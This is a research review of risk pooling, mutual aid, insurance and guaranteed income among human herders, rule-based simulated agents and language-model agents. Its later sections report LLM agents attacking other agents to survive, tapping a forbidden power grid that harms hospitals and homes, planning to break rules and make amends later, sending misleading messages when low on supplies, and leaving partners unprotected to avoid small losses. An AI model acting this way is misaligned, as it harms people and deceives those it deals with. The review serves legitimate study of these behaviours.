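A member of a need-based system can cheat by asking for help without needing it or by refusing to help when able. Failing to repay help does not count as cheating. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, points out that detecting either kind of cheating requires knowing only the size of the request and what each partner owns, so nobody has to keep a record of past gifts.

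But partners do have to see each other's wealth. Cattle are hard to hide, although a Maasai herder can place animals in someone else's herd and still own them. Aktipis and colleagues checked whether this practice hid much wealth. The correlation between the number of animals in a herder's herd and the number the herder owned was 0.98 among 183 Mukogodo Maasai herders in Kenya and 0.97 among 44 Karimojong herders in Uganda. A neighbour who counts the animals in a herd therefore gets a good idea of the herder's wealth.

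People cheat more when they can hide what they have. Claessens designed an online game in which players manage herds, suffer disasters and ask each other for cattle. *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021) reports three experiments with 82, 80 and 42 American participants. Players whose herds were hidden were more likely to ask for help they didn't need and to refuse requests they could have met. A safety net that software agents ran themselves would face the same problem, because a program can misreport its balance or move resources to another account. Self-driving cars that shared tokens, for example, would need a record of balances that other cars could check.

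Refusing to give does much more damage than asking without need. Lightner and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 16 herders in which everyone cheated at the same rate. Asking every year regardless of need had almost no effect on survival, as long as herders in real need also asked. Refusals steadily reduced survival, until only about a quarter of herders remained viable after 50 years. Larger groups lost more from refusals because they had more to gain from sharing.

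An unnecessary request does little harm in this model because donors give only animals they don't need to survive, and recipients can pass those animals on later. A refusal can force a herder out permanently. But all the herders asked without need equally often, so none could gain much at the others' expense. The results therefore don't show how an honest group would fare with one member that constantly asked for more and never gave anything back.

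Real herders seem to tolerate requests that fall short of desperate need. Lightner and colleagues asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania to imagine that they had 20 cows and that an osotua partner asked for some. The average offer was 2.8 cows when the partner had lost cattle in a drought and 2.4 when the partner wanted cattle to pay for marriage to a second wife. Only one person refused to give anything. It is easier to give away imaginary cows than real ones, but the answers suggest that people see reasons to help besides survival.

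In the simulations, the threshold is 64 animals for everyone. *Design principles for risk-pooling systems* (2021) recommends that participants agree on what counts as need, but agents with different ethics might not manage to. An agent that values only survival might regard the second request as cheating, while one that values family life might regard a refusal as cheating. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* reviews experiments suggesting that people often share according to need when the needs are clear and visible to everyone.

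Carelessness is harder to spot than either form of cheating. A herder who knows that a partner will replace lost animals has less reason to guard them, and the partner can't tell from the size of the herd whether bad luck or neglect caused the loss. Osotua partners are supposed to treat their herds and each other with restraint, respect and responsibility, which limits this moral hazard.

People can also avoid careless or stingy partners by choosing well. In a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Aktipis describes, agents that always cooperated but left any partner that defected did better than agents using any other strategy tested, including copying the partner's last move. Leaving requires no memory or reputation system. But osotua bonds are supposed to be unbreakable, so Maasai herders have to be selective before they form one. An agent with few alternatives, such as a car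 that meets whatever traffic is on its road, can't rely on leaving bad partners or on choosing good ones in advance.

### When everyone loses at once

Risk pooling depends on someone having a surplus when someone else is in need. Suppose two herders have 80 animals each, and each needs at least 64 to stay in. If one loses 30%, leaving 56, the other can give the missing 8 and keep 72. If both lose 30%, neither has any to spare and both drop out, however generous they are.

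Hao, Armbruster and Hütt (2015), in *Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks*, studied this problem in a network of 100 herders with an average of four osotua partners each. Every run had about 500 disasters over 50 years, or about one per herder every ten years, but their timing and location varied. In some runs, the disasters were scattered at random. In others, they struck many herders at about the same time, as a recession does, or struck the same places repeatedly, as earthquakes do.

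Sharing raised herders' survival by more than half compared with isolation. But survival was lowest when disasters came in bursts, and the network of who could ask whom then made no difference because few herders had anything to give.

Survival was highest when disasters kept hitting the same places, because many of them struck herders who had already dropped out and did no further harm. The remaining herds grew undisturbed. Hao and colleagues call this "masking", and it occurred even among isolated herders. A society can therefore have a high survival rate because a small group suffers nearly all the disasters.

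Networks with more links between distant herders did better when disasters were concentrated in particular places. By the same logic, Maasai herders in the dry lowlands look for partners in the wetter highlands. Adding partners also helps, though Aktipis reports that it helps less once a network is already large and well connected. Cronk lists sufficient scale as one of the principles of a good risk-pooling system.

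For artificial agents, distance may matter less than differences in design. Cars that run the same software make poor insurance partners, because a single fault could disable them all at once. Cars from rival manufacturers would be less likely to fail together. Differences between designers make it harder to agree on rules but could make a pool more robust.

A provider with resources from outside the affected group can help when mutual aid can't, as India's work guarantee did after poor monsoons. Osotua is better suited to one family's bad luck, so the two kinds of safety net could complement each other.

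### Insurance for contributors

Osotua protects members from bad luck with their herds, but agents may also need protection from each other's failure to cooperate. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) proposes an insurer that offers anyone who cooperates a policy worth slightly more than their cost of cooperating. It finds that everyone may then cooperate without anyone buying a policy, plausibly because the offer gives everyone reason to expect others to cooperate, and an agent confident of this doesn't need cover. Deposit insurance works similarly.

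Zhang, Zhang and Cao (2015), in *How insurance affects altruistic provision in threshold public goods games*, modelled a case where agents do buy insurance. Members of a group each decide whether to contribute 1 unit to a shared project, such as a dam. If contributions reach a threshold, everyone benefits, including those who gave nothing. If they fall short, the contributors lose what they gave. A contributor can pay a premium for insurance that compensates it if the project fails. Free-riders can't buy insurance, since they have nothing at stake.

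Suppose a successful project is worth 3 units to each member, the premium is 0.5 and the compensation is 2. These numbers are illustrative:

| | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | 3 | 0 |
| Uninsured contributor | 2 | −1 |
| Insured contributor | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If almost nobody contributes, the project fails and insured contributors do better than free-riders, so contributing spreads. If almost everyone contributes, the project succeeds without any one member's help, so free-riding does better. The population therefore settles on a mix of insured contributors and free-riders.

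Zhang and colleagues found four possible outcomes, which depend on the compensation and on how much contributors gain from the project itself:

- If both are too low, everyone ends up free-riding.
- If the compensation exceeds the contribution plus the premium, but the project alone can't sustain uninsured contributors, insured contributors survive alongside free-riders whatever the starting mix.
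- If the project is attractive enough but the compensation is too low, either uninsured contributors survive alongside free-riders or everyone free-rides, depending on how many contribute at the start.
- If both are high enough, the contributors who survive alongside free-riders may be insured or uninsured, again depending on the start.

A higher threshold also encouraged contributions, but in one version of the model the group's total reward equals the threshold, so raising the threshold makes the project more valuable as well. Contributions were also higher when money beyond the threshold improved the project instead of going to waste.

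The money-back guarantee that Dawes and colleagues tested did no better than an ordinary dilemma, perhaps partly because it didn't compensate contributors generously enough. A free refund returns exactly what a contributor gave, so if the project fails, the contributor only ends up level with a free-rider. In the model, contributors must end up ahead of free-riders when the project fails for insurance to rescue a group in which nobody contributes. But that gives contributors a reason to welcome failure, and an insured agent that could sabotage the project might do so.

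In a later model, from Du's (2018) *Insurance optimizes complex interactive and cooperative behaviors in public goods games*, agents choose between playing only with their own type and contributing to a global project. Insurance made them more likely to contribute globally. The model is relevant to societies of unlike agents, though its types are labels rather than moral views.

Neither model shows that a group could pay for such insurance itself. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, strategies spread according to their average payoffs, and insured contributors differ from uninsured ones only in paying the premium and receiving compensation. They can therefore outcompete uninsured contributors only if their compensation exceeds their premiums on average. In the example above, this happens when the project fails more than one time in four, and the insurer then loses money. Zhang and colleagues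 say that the premium should be high enough to reward the insurer for the risk, but an agent that cares only about its average payoff would not buy insurance at that price. A cautious agent might still pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss. Without enough cautious agents, the insurer would need a subsidy from outside the group or a compulsory levy, and the agents would no longer be running the safety net themselves.

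## What happens when the agents really do hold different ethics?

Milkowski and colleagues proposed a basic income for agents with differing ethics, but every agent that received one in the Sugarscape studies was greedy. Any claim that it would work in a mixed population is an extrapolation. Other researchers have studied populations with mixed ethics but no basic income, and their results suggest who would benefit from one.

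### A mixture is not an average

Kremer-Herman and Gupta ran 100 Sugarscape societies at each level of selfishness, from pure altruism (*s* = 0) to pure egoism (*s* = 1):

| Selfishness weight *s* | Societies that died out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.80 | 0% to 2% |
| 0.81 to 0.85 | 5% |
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 21% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.96 to 0.99 | 67% |
| 1 | 62% |

A tiny amount of self-interest was enough to save the altruists. A pure altruist gives no weight to its own death, so it will die for the smallest benefit to a neighbour. With a self-interest weight of *s* = 0.01, a loss of 100 to itself counts as 1 and a gain of 1 to a neighbour counts as 0.99, so it no longer makes that trade.

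Uniform societies did well when selfishness was below 0.8, but Kremer-Herman and Gupta warn that a mixed society with the same average selfishness might fare differently.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose half the agents are egoists, half are altruists, and they meet at random. Two egoists get 1 each, and two altruists get 3 each. When an egoist meets an altruist, the egoist gets 5 and the altruist gets 0. Egoists average 3 and altruists 1.5, so a pair produces 4.5 units on average. Two utilitarians would produce 6, although the average selfishness weight is 0.5 in both societies.

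If each agent needs 1 unit to survive, the only agents that die are altruists that met egoists. A guarantee of 1 unit would save these altruists, but it would also let egoists keep exploiting them.

### Learning agents that choose their partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put nine moral types into one population. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one exploited the other. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs. The other eight types learned from a moral reward:

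| Type | Reward in each round | Antisocial opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The two players' total payoff | Minus the total payoff |
| Deontological (norm-based) | −5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated last time | +5 for doing so |
| Equality (virtue-based) | 1 minus the gap between the payoffs as a share of their total | The gap as a share of the total |
| Kindness (virtue-based) | +5 for cooperating | +5 for defecting |

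Tennant and colleagues ran nine populations 20 times each. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the other 15 had last done, picked a partner and played one round. Agents learned both whom to pick and how to play.

About 70% of agents ended up cooperating when the majority was utilitarian or kind, and about 60% when it was deontological. In all three populations, 10 of the 16 agents (62.5%) were utilitarian, deontological or kind. The cooperation rates therefore mostly reflect how many cooperative agents the experimenters included, and there is little sign that these agents led the others to cooperate.

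Selfish agents mostly defected. Late in training, they cooperated only about 10% of the time when most of the others were utilitarian, but close to 40% when most of the others valued equality. Equality agents are as satisfied with mutual defection as with mutual cooperation, so they have a reason to match what they expect their partner to do. That may have made them harder to exploit than agents that cooperated with everyone.

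The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they preferred to play with aggressive agents that exploited them. This happened because their reward penalized them only for defecting against a partner that had cooperated last time. All agents moved at random 5% of the time, so even a committed cooperator defected by accident in about 2.5% of rounds. With a cooperative partner, those accidents lowered a deontological agent's reward by 0.125 points per round on average (2.5% of the 5-point penalty). The agent could therefore best avoid breaking its rule by seeking out defectors.

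Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type. Aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents did especially well when deontological agents were the majority. Across the populations, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more than prosocial ones. In the mostly selfish population, many of the other types chose selfish partners about as often as they chose anyone else, so exploiting others didn't necessarily make an agent unpopular.

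As in the earlier games, a flat payment would not change which move selfish or utilitarian agents prefer in a single round. Four of the other types ignore payoffs. The payment would make equality agents less averse to exploitation. With a payment of 2, exploitation leaves the players with 6 and 2 instead of 4 and 0, which raises the equality score from 0 to 0.5. But equal outcomes still score 1, so equality agents would still prefer them.

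Agents in this model can't die, so a payment couldn't help by keeping victims alive. If they could die, a payment would protect the deontological agents from the consequences of their choice of partners, and those agents would keep enriching the exploiters.

### When exploiters lose their reputation

Exploiters do worse if others hear about their behaviour and respond to it. In *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, Hegde, Agarwal and Rao simulated agents that usually played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate to any degree. In 5% of interactions, an agent instead gave 20 units to a neighbour or stole 20 from one. An agent's "level of ethics" was its probability of giving. News of each gift or theft reached 80% of the population, and agents cooperated more with partners that their neighbours thought well of.

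Unethical agents were richer at first but poorer in the long run. In three versions of the simulation, ethical agents overtook them after 165, 88 and 54 rounds. This happened soonest in the version where opinions reacted most strongly to gifts and thefts. After 1,500 rounds, wealth rose steeply with an agent's level of ethics.

Even in populations where 90 of 100 agents would usually steal, total wealth rose steeply with the ethics of the other ten. Gifts and thefts only move resources between agents, so the extra wealth must have come from more cooperation in the dilemma.

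But the model's design favours ethical agents. An agent's level of ethics affects only its gifts and thefts, so even the worst thief cooperates with partners of good reputation. An egoist that also exploited its partners in the dilemma would be harder to contain.

A guarantee could complement reputation by helping honest agents survive until their reputation benefits them. In Hegde and colleagues' model, they would need that protection for between 54 and 165 rounds. This is an inference, because the model didn't include starvation or a basic income. Reputation also depends on reliable information about who did what, which cars from rival manufacturers might not share.

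### Selfishness that changes with circumstances

A guarantee could have a larger effect on agents whose ethics depend on how well they are doing. Kremer-Herman and Jiang built such agents in Sugarscape. At the end of each turn, an agent calculates how many steps it could survive without gathering anything more. Its selfishness weight, which stays between 0 and 1, rises by 0.01 if that number has fallen since its last turn and drops by 0.01 otherwise.

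They compared these agents with ones whose selfishness never changed, using 200 starting positions for each kind of society and no basic income:

| Starting ethics | Died out, fixed selfishness | Died out, adjustable selfishness |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist (*s* = 0) | 83 | 61 |
| Utilitarian (*s* = 0.5) | 0 | 13 |
| Egoist (*s* = 1) | 89 | 26 |

Adjustment helped societies that started at either extreme, especially the egoist ones, but harmed the utilitarian ones. Kremer-Herman and Jiang attribute the 13 utilitarian extinctions to a sharp drop in selfishness during the violent early period, when agents needed to look after themselves.

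Average selfishness settled at about 52% in societies that began as egoist and 25% in those that began as altruist, but both averages count extinct societies as zero. This makes the former egoists seem close to utilitarian. In surviving societies, the averages were about 60% and 36%, so the former egoists still gave themselves more weight than a utilitarian would, though they were well within the range where uniform societies rarely died out.

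These results suggest that a guarantee could make such agents more considerate, although the study didn't test this. For example, an egoist with plenty of spice might hold 10 sugar, need 2 per step and gather only 1. Without a payment, it ends its turn with 9 sugar, so its selfishness stays at the maximum. With a payment of 1 sugar, it still has 10, so its selfishness drops to 0.99. After 50 turns like this, its selfishness would be 0.5. Sugarscape agents can live for up to 100 turns.

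The rule might also overreact. It responds to changes in an agent's reserves, however large or small those reserves are. A starving agent that finds a little food becomes less selfish, while a rich agent that loses a little becomes more selfish. If a payment covered everything an agent needed, the agent's reserves would never shrink, and it would drift towards pure altruism. Societies of pure altruists often died out, though guaranteed food might prevent some of their needless sacrifices.

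In a mixed population, the same payment could make adjustable agents more generous without changing their greedy neighbours, and the adjustable agents would then be easier to exploit. Kremer-Herman and Jiang suggest future runs that start with a full range of agents, from altruists to egoists. In their own runs, all agents began with the same weight and later differed only because of luck.

### Language-model agents with four moralities

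AI agents may differ in their ethics even if nobody tells them to. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reports that language models facing a social dilemma split into egoistic and altruistic types, and that changing the prompt did not alter this split.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, assigned moralities to agents directly. Their simulated hunter-gatherers all ran on the same language model, GPT-5-mini, with prompts that gave each agent one of four types:

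- universal agents help anyone and harm nobody, even when others exploit them
- reciprocal agents help those who treat others well in return
- kin-focused agents help only their family
- selfish agents help nobody, including their own children

Each run started with two agents of each type. They could gather plants, hunt together, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parent's type. Zhou and colleagues counted which types were still alive after 80 steps:

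| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Several types could survive in the same run, and in two runs everyone died. Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable and that selfishness did badly. The evidence is stronger for the universal and selfish agents than for the reciprocal ones. By the paper's outcome labels, reciprocal agents survived in only 6 runs, not 10. With two founders per type and as few as four runs per setting, one unlucky hunt could change the ranking.

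Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the selfish agents' failure to "self-purging". In one run with scarce food, a selfish agent attacked the only other selfish agent at step 2 because it considered a rival of its own type the most dangerous. The victim never fought back, and instead tried to arrange cooperative hunts.

But other agents helped eliminate the selfish ones. At step 1 of the same run, before either selfish agent had attacked anyone, a reciprocal agent proposed that the others build up their strength and then eliminate both. A kin-focused agent killed one at step 10, and the coalition killed the other at step 15. Agents could see each other's moral types, and the others targeted these two for their ethics rather than for anything they had done. This is a serious problem for a safety net meant to cover everyone. Groups may agree on a guaranteed minimum when no one knows what position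 they will hold, yet refuse to fund one for agents they see as a threat.

Hiding the moral types delayed this kind of exclusion but didn't prevent it. In one run with hidden types, the selfish families lasted about 30 steps longer, but they starved after the other families noticed that they never shared food and left them out of hunts.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a "cost of moral judgement". It takes time to work out whom to trust, and an agent that judges wrongly can turn away a good partner. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents. Universal agents helped everyone regardless of type, and they survived in all four of those runs. A flat payment has the same advantage, because the provider doesn't need to judge anyone's character.

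No agent in these runs had a guaranteed income, but comparing the runs with plentiful and scarce food gives a rough idea of its possible effects. Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs when food was plentiful and in none of four when it was scarce. With plenty of food, they benefited from the universal agents' help while saving their own surplus for their families. Extra resources may therefore favour agents with narrow loyalties over those that help everyone. A guaranteed income might have a different effect because it would reach every agent, whereas plentiful plants go only to those who collect them.

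A guarantee might help most when agents have children. A parent lost 10 health points by having a child, and the child started with 2 or 3. In one run with less time to talk, a kin-focused parent had 5 points left after a birth and gave 2 to its child. The parent then starved, and the child died soon after. Nobody had attacked them, so a small regular supply of food could have saved both.

These agents were following instructions to act out a morality, and they all shared one model, so agents from rival companies could differ more. The results are even weaker evidence about people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a group of language-model agents can match a human group's overall cooperation even when the individual agents follow different rules from people.

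### The missing experiment

Sugarscape already has most of what a direct test would need. Researchers could mix greedy and utilitarian agents and vary four things:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Share of greedy agents at the start | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% |
| Payment of each resource per step | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| Source of the payment | new resources, a levy on agents' stores, or a comparison run with the same amount of extra food on the land |
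| Combat loot cap | 1, 2, 3 |

The extra food on the land matters because the earlier studies can't separate the effect of a guarantee from that of a larger food supply. If greedy agents can seize most of the extra food, a payment to each agent should protect the others better. The levy would add no new food to the society, because agents would share only what it raised, up to the planned payment.

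There are 150 combinations, because the source makes no difference when the payment is zero. With 200 starting positions each, that makes 30,000 runs, about three times as many as Kremer-Herman and Gupta did. A gap of about 10 percentage points in extinctions would then be unlikely to arise by chance.

Each starting position should have the same agents in the same places, with the ethics assigned at random, so that greedy agents don't happen to start with better eyesight or richer land. Children should inherit their parent's ethics, so that the mix can change over time. The researchers should also repeat a sample of the runs without disease, because disease may explain why large payments did harm.

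Survival alone would not settle the question. Five measures would:

- **Extinctions and population**, with extinct societies reported separately instead of counted as zero.
- **Survival by type**, especially in the violent first 50 steps, because an average can hide who loses, as it did with mixed pairs of herders.
- **Who kills whom**, to show whether the payment protects utilitarians or keeps them alive for greedy agents to kill later.
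- **Changes in choice**. At each turn, the software could calculate what the same agent would have done without that step's payment. This would separate a change in conduct from a change in who is alive.
- **Net resources**, after subtracting the levy or the food that came from outside.

The case for a safety net would be strong if, in societies that were 25% to 75% greedy, the payment prevented more extinctions than putting the same amount of food on the land, and if utilitarians kept their share of the population. It would be stronger if both results also held under the levy. If societies survived only because greedy agents had replaced everyone else, the payment would have failed to preserve the mixture of ethics it was supposed to protect.

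A further set of runs could replace the utilitarians with agents that adjust their selfishness. If the payment made these agents more considerate and they still survived among greedy neighbours, the payment would have increased cooperation itself. If they became more considerate but then died out, designers would need to combine the payment with protection from attack.

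## How do language-model agents respond to scarcity and to guarantees?

A greedy Sugarscape agent applies the same rule whether it is starving or rich. Language-model agents have no fixed decision rule, and their behavior can change with the description of their situation in their prompt. A guarantee could therefore affect them in ways it could not affect a greedy agent. In experiments, many models cooperate less when low earnings could end their participation. The evidence that abundance makes them cooperate more is weaker, and none of the studies below varied a guaranteed income.

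### When a bad month means bankruptcy

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Each model ran a business and dealt with one other player. The prompt gave cooperation a moral meaning through one of three stories:

- Business partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and share them.
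- Rival AI companies can protect their users' privacy or neglect it for profit.
- Rival makers of a cleaning product advertised as safe can cut costs by making it harmful.

The other player followed a script and either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the settings, the prompt also included a rule that a player whose earnings fell below 20 in any month would go bankrupt, which ended the run.

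In the prisoner's dilemma version of the cleaning story, two honest companies share the month's customers equally. A company that cheats alone takes 75% of them. If both cheat, the scandal shrinks the market to 60 customers, and each company gets 30. Suppose there are 72 customers, each worth 1 unit. Two honest companies earn 36 each. If only one cheats, it earns 54, while its honest rival earns 18 and goes bankrupt. Only an honest company whose rival cheats risks bankruptcy. Two honest companies earn more than two cheating ones only when the market has more than 60 customers, and each honest company then earns more than 30.

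The table shows how often each model made the moral choice, averaged over the three stories, both games and both kinds of partner. In the public goods game, the figure is the share of its money the model contributed. The averages come from Backmann and colleagues' published detailed results.

| Model | No bankruptcy rule | Bankruptcy rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% |
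| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 62% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 4% |
| **Average** | **47%** | **36%** |

Every model except DeepSeek-V3 scored lower under the bankruptcy rule, although Backmann and colleagues write that all of them did. Each setting had only five runs, so small differences, such as Gemini's, mean little. Claude's whole decline came from the prisoner's dilemma, where its score fell from 58% to 18%.

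The risk of exploitation explains only part of the decline. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average fell from 22% to 15% with a partner that always defected, but from 35% to 20% with one that always cooperated. Claude's score with the cooperative partner fell from 93% to 29%. Cooperating with that partner was safe, and the models saw its move after every round. They may have defected at first out of caution and then continued because it gave them a higher payoff.

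### Would removing the risk restore cooperation?

The runs without the bankruptcy rule suggest that a guarantee could raise the average from 36% back to 47%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a flat payment of 5 would be enough, because an exploited cooperator earns more than 15 whenever the market is above 60, so the payment would always lift it above 20.

But the prompts in the runs without the bankruptcy rule never mentioned bankruptcy. A prompt that described a guarantee would probably also have to describe the danger, and mentioning bankruptcy might make a model more cautious or selfish even if the guarantee had removed the danger. A fair test would need a third set of runs with both the bankruptcy rule and a payment that makes bankruptcy impossible.

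As in the earlier games, a guarantee also does not remove greed. Qwen3 chose the moral option only 12% of the time when nothing threatened it, so a guarantee could restore little cooperation.

Some models may not respond to the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines a game in which players contribute to avert a shared loss. When scripted partners made every contribution a waste, every model still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Models with habits this strong might behave the same way with or without a safety net.

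Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, came closer to testing assured survival. Four copies of one model had to last 13 turns, and each used 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give each other power or tap a forbidden grid. They were warned that tapping the grid, which supplied hospitals and homes, would harm people. When power was scarce, all four could survive by taking equal shares of the battery. In the two more generous settings, each started with enough power to survive without taking anything.

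Five of the eleven models changed their ethical behaviour significantly with the supply of power. Qwen-2.5-72B tapped the grid 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when it was most plentiful. Assured survival therefore prevented more than a third of its violations, but the model still tapped the grid in 37% of its turns when it had no need to. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid under any conditions. The agents gave each other almost no power, whether or not they had plenty.

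Another change to the prompt reduced violations more than abundant power did. Mohammadi and Yavari kept a running "guilt" score for each agent, which rose when the agent tapped the grid, and a "satisfaction" score, which rose when it helped others. Once a score was high enough, they added a statement to the prompt that the agent felt guilty or satisfied. When power was scarce, this cut Qwen's violations from 31.3 to 6.9. Similar moral instructions given at the start of the run cut them only to 20.8, and some agents then planned to break the rule and make amends later.

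### When the guarantee rewards staying out

A guarantee can discourage cooperation if an agent receives it only by not cooperating. The stag hunt has such a guarantee, because an agent that hunts hare gets the same amount whatever the others do.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model's behaviour in such games changed during training. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, learned to work in teams of up to nine agents that shared one reward. At ten points during training, the researchers had copies of the model play games it was not trained on.

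In the stag hunt game, eight agents chose between hunting stag and hunting hare in each of three rounds. Hunting stag succeeded only if at least six agents chose it, while hunting hare guaranteed 4 tokens, the game's currency. During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the hare when explaining their choices rose from 84% early in training to 96–100% from step 150 of 200 onward. One wrote, "It's the safe play and guarantees 4 more tokens." Openly self-interested language did not become more common. Most agents already mentioned the guarantee when nearly all chose stag, so awareness of it can't explain the change in their choices. Later versions of the model seem to have given the guarantee more weight.

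Agents also influenced each other. If each had independently chosen stag 56% of the time, at least six of the eight would have done so in only about 24% of rounds, but groups succeeded in about half. Some groups must have kept hunting stag together while others gave up, often after an early failure.

Suppose a successful stag hunt brings each hunter 8 tokens and a failed one brings nothing. If hunting hare guarantees 4 tokens, an agent should hunt stag when it sees at least a 50% chance that enough others will join. If the hare guarantee rises to 6, the agent needs at least a 75% chance. If the guarantee instead stays at 4 and a provider promises 2 tokens to anyone whose stag hunt fails, a one-third chance is enough.

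Zarov and colleagues did not vary the guarantee or protect agents whose stag hunt failed, so their experiment doesn't test these predictions directly. But the language-model agents in it did pass up a better joint outcome, citing a guaranteed payoff. A platform that paid agents for turning down joint projects could expect the same result. A flat payment to every agent would avoid this problem, because agents would keep it whatever they chose.

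Contributions in the public goods game rose and fell during training. The table shows the average share of their tokens that agents contributed when nobody could punish them:

| Training step | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 150 | 31% |
| 200 | 51% |

When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Without punishment, groups usually started generously and gave less over time. In 71% of runs from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. Agents that stop giving when there is no later round probably gave earlier to encourage others, and refunding lost contributions would not give them a reason to keep giving.

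Zarov and colleagues conclude that the model's cooperation lasted when others enforced it or when it was advantageous within the game, and declined when it depended on trust. They did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not be the cause of this pattern.

### Will an agent pay to protect another?

A safety net can also fail because agents stop making efforts that mainly benefit others. Malenfant (2026) built a game around this problem in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each have a task with one hidden unsafe option that only their partner can discover. To discover it, the partner must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn 0.35 on a job of its own. The partner bears this whole cost, but the warning it can then post protects the other agent.

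In the clearest test, a script played the partner, and success was worth 1 point to the team. The model received a share α of that point. If the fee was *k*, investigating was in the model's own interest when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

With a fee of 0.10, the model needed a share of more than 0.45. Investigating was still good for the team at any smaller share, because it cost 0.45 and produced 1. Malenfant varied the fee and the share and recorded how often each model investigated when it stood to lose 0.05, break even or gain 0.05:

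| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

These models left their partners unprotected when protecting them meant a small private loss, but they made the effort again when they received a slightly larger share of the team's success. Claude Fable 5, however, investigated in 98% of the decisions where it lost more than it gained by doing so, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

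The fee also mattered when models played both parts. As it rose from 0 to 0.40, the share of cases Opus investigated fell from 100% to 13%, and its teams' success rate fell from 93% to zero.

Rewriting the agents' instructions raised success, but sometimes by teaching them a shortcut. When software rewrote the prompts to raise the team's score, teams of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went from 22% success to 100%, but they almost stopped investigating. The option with the highest advertised value had always been the unsafe one, and the new prompts told agents to avoid it. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5%. A method called CREDIT, which rewards investigation only when it improves the result, produced prompts that kept agents investigating after the pattern changed.

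Under this formula, a flat safety-net payment would leave the required share at 0.45, but a floor that tops up lower payoffs could discourage investigation. With a share of 0.5 and a fee of 0.10, a model ends with 0.55 if it investigates and 0.50 if it does its own job. A floor of 0.55 would remove that difference. Malenfant's models had no insurance, so the study measures free-riding on hidden effort but does not test whether protection makes models careless.

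### Scarcity and plenty in simulated societies

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world like Sugarscape, where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill each other for it. The prompts did not tell them to survive. Some models often shared when energy was plentiful, which a greedy Sugarscape agent never does.

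In the next experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. Neither Claude model attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. One agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Standing still used 1 unit per step, so a guaranteed 1 unit per step would have kept both agents alive. Nobody has reported whether GPT-4o would stop attacking if it had that guarantee.

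Scarcity can also affect honesty. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents with low stocks had 58% higher odds of sending misaligned messages. The link held up in several checks, but when AI judges were used in other ways to label the messages, the increase was only 10% to 36%, which could be due to chance. The agents may have misled others to get supplies or just checked their facts less carefully.

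Agents can also respond to need by helping. In *The Energy Society* (2026), by Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, five small language models used energy for every word they generated and earned it by answering test questions. The larger models used more energy per word. An agent that ran out of energy stopped working until another agent donated some.

Agents prompted to maximise their own energy never donated, and the two largest models ran out of energy in every run. When agents were prompted to maximise the group's total energy, those two models received 59 donations over five runs, which resembled need-based transfers. In a version where larger models used no more energy than smaller ones, no agent ran out or donated, whatever the goal.

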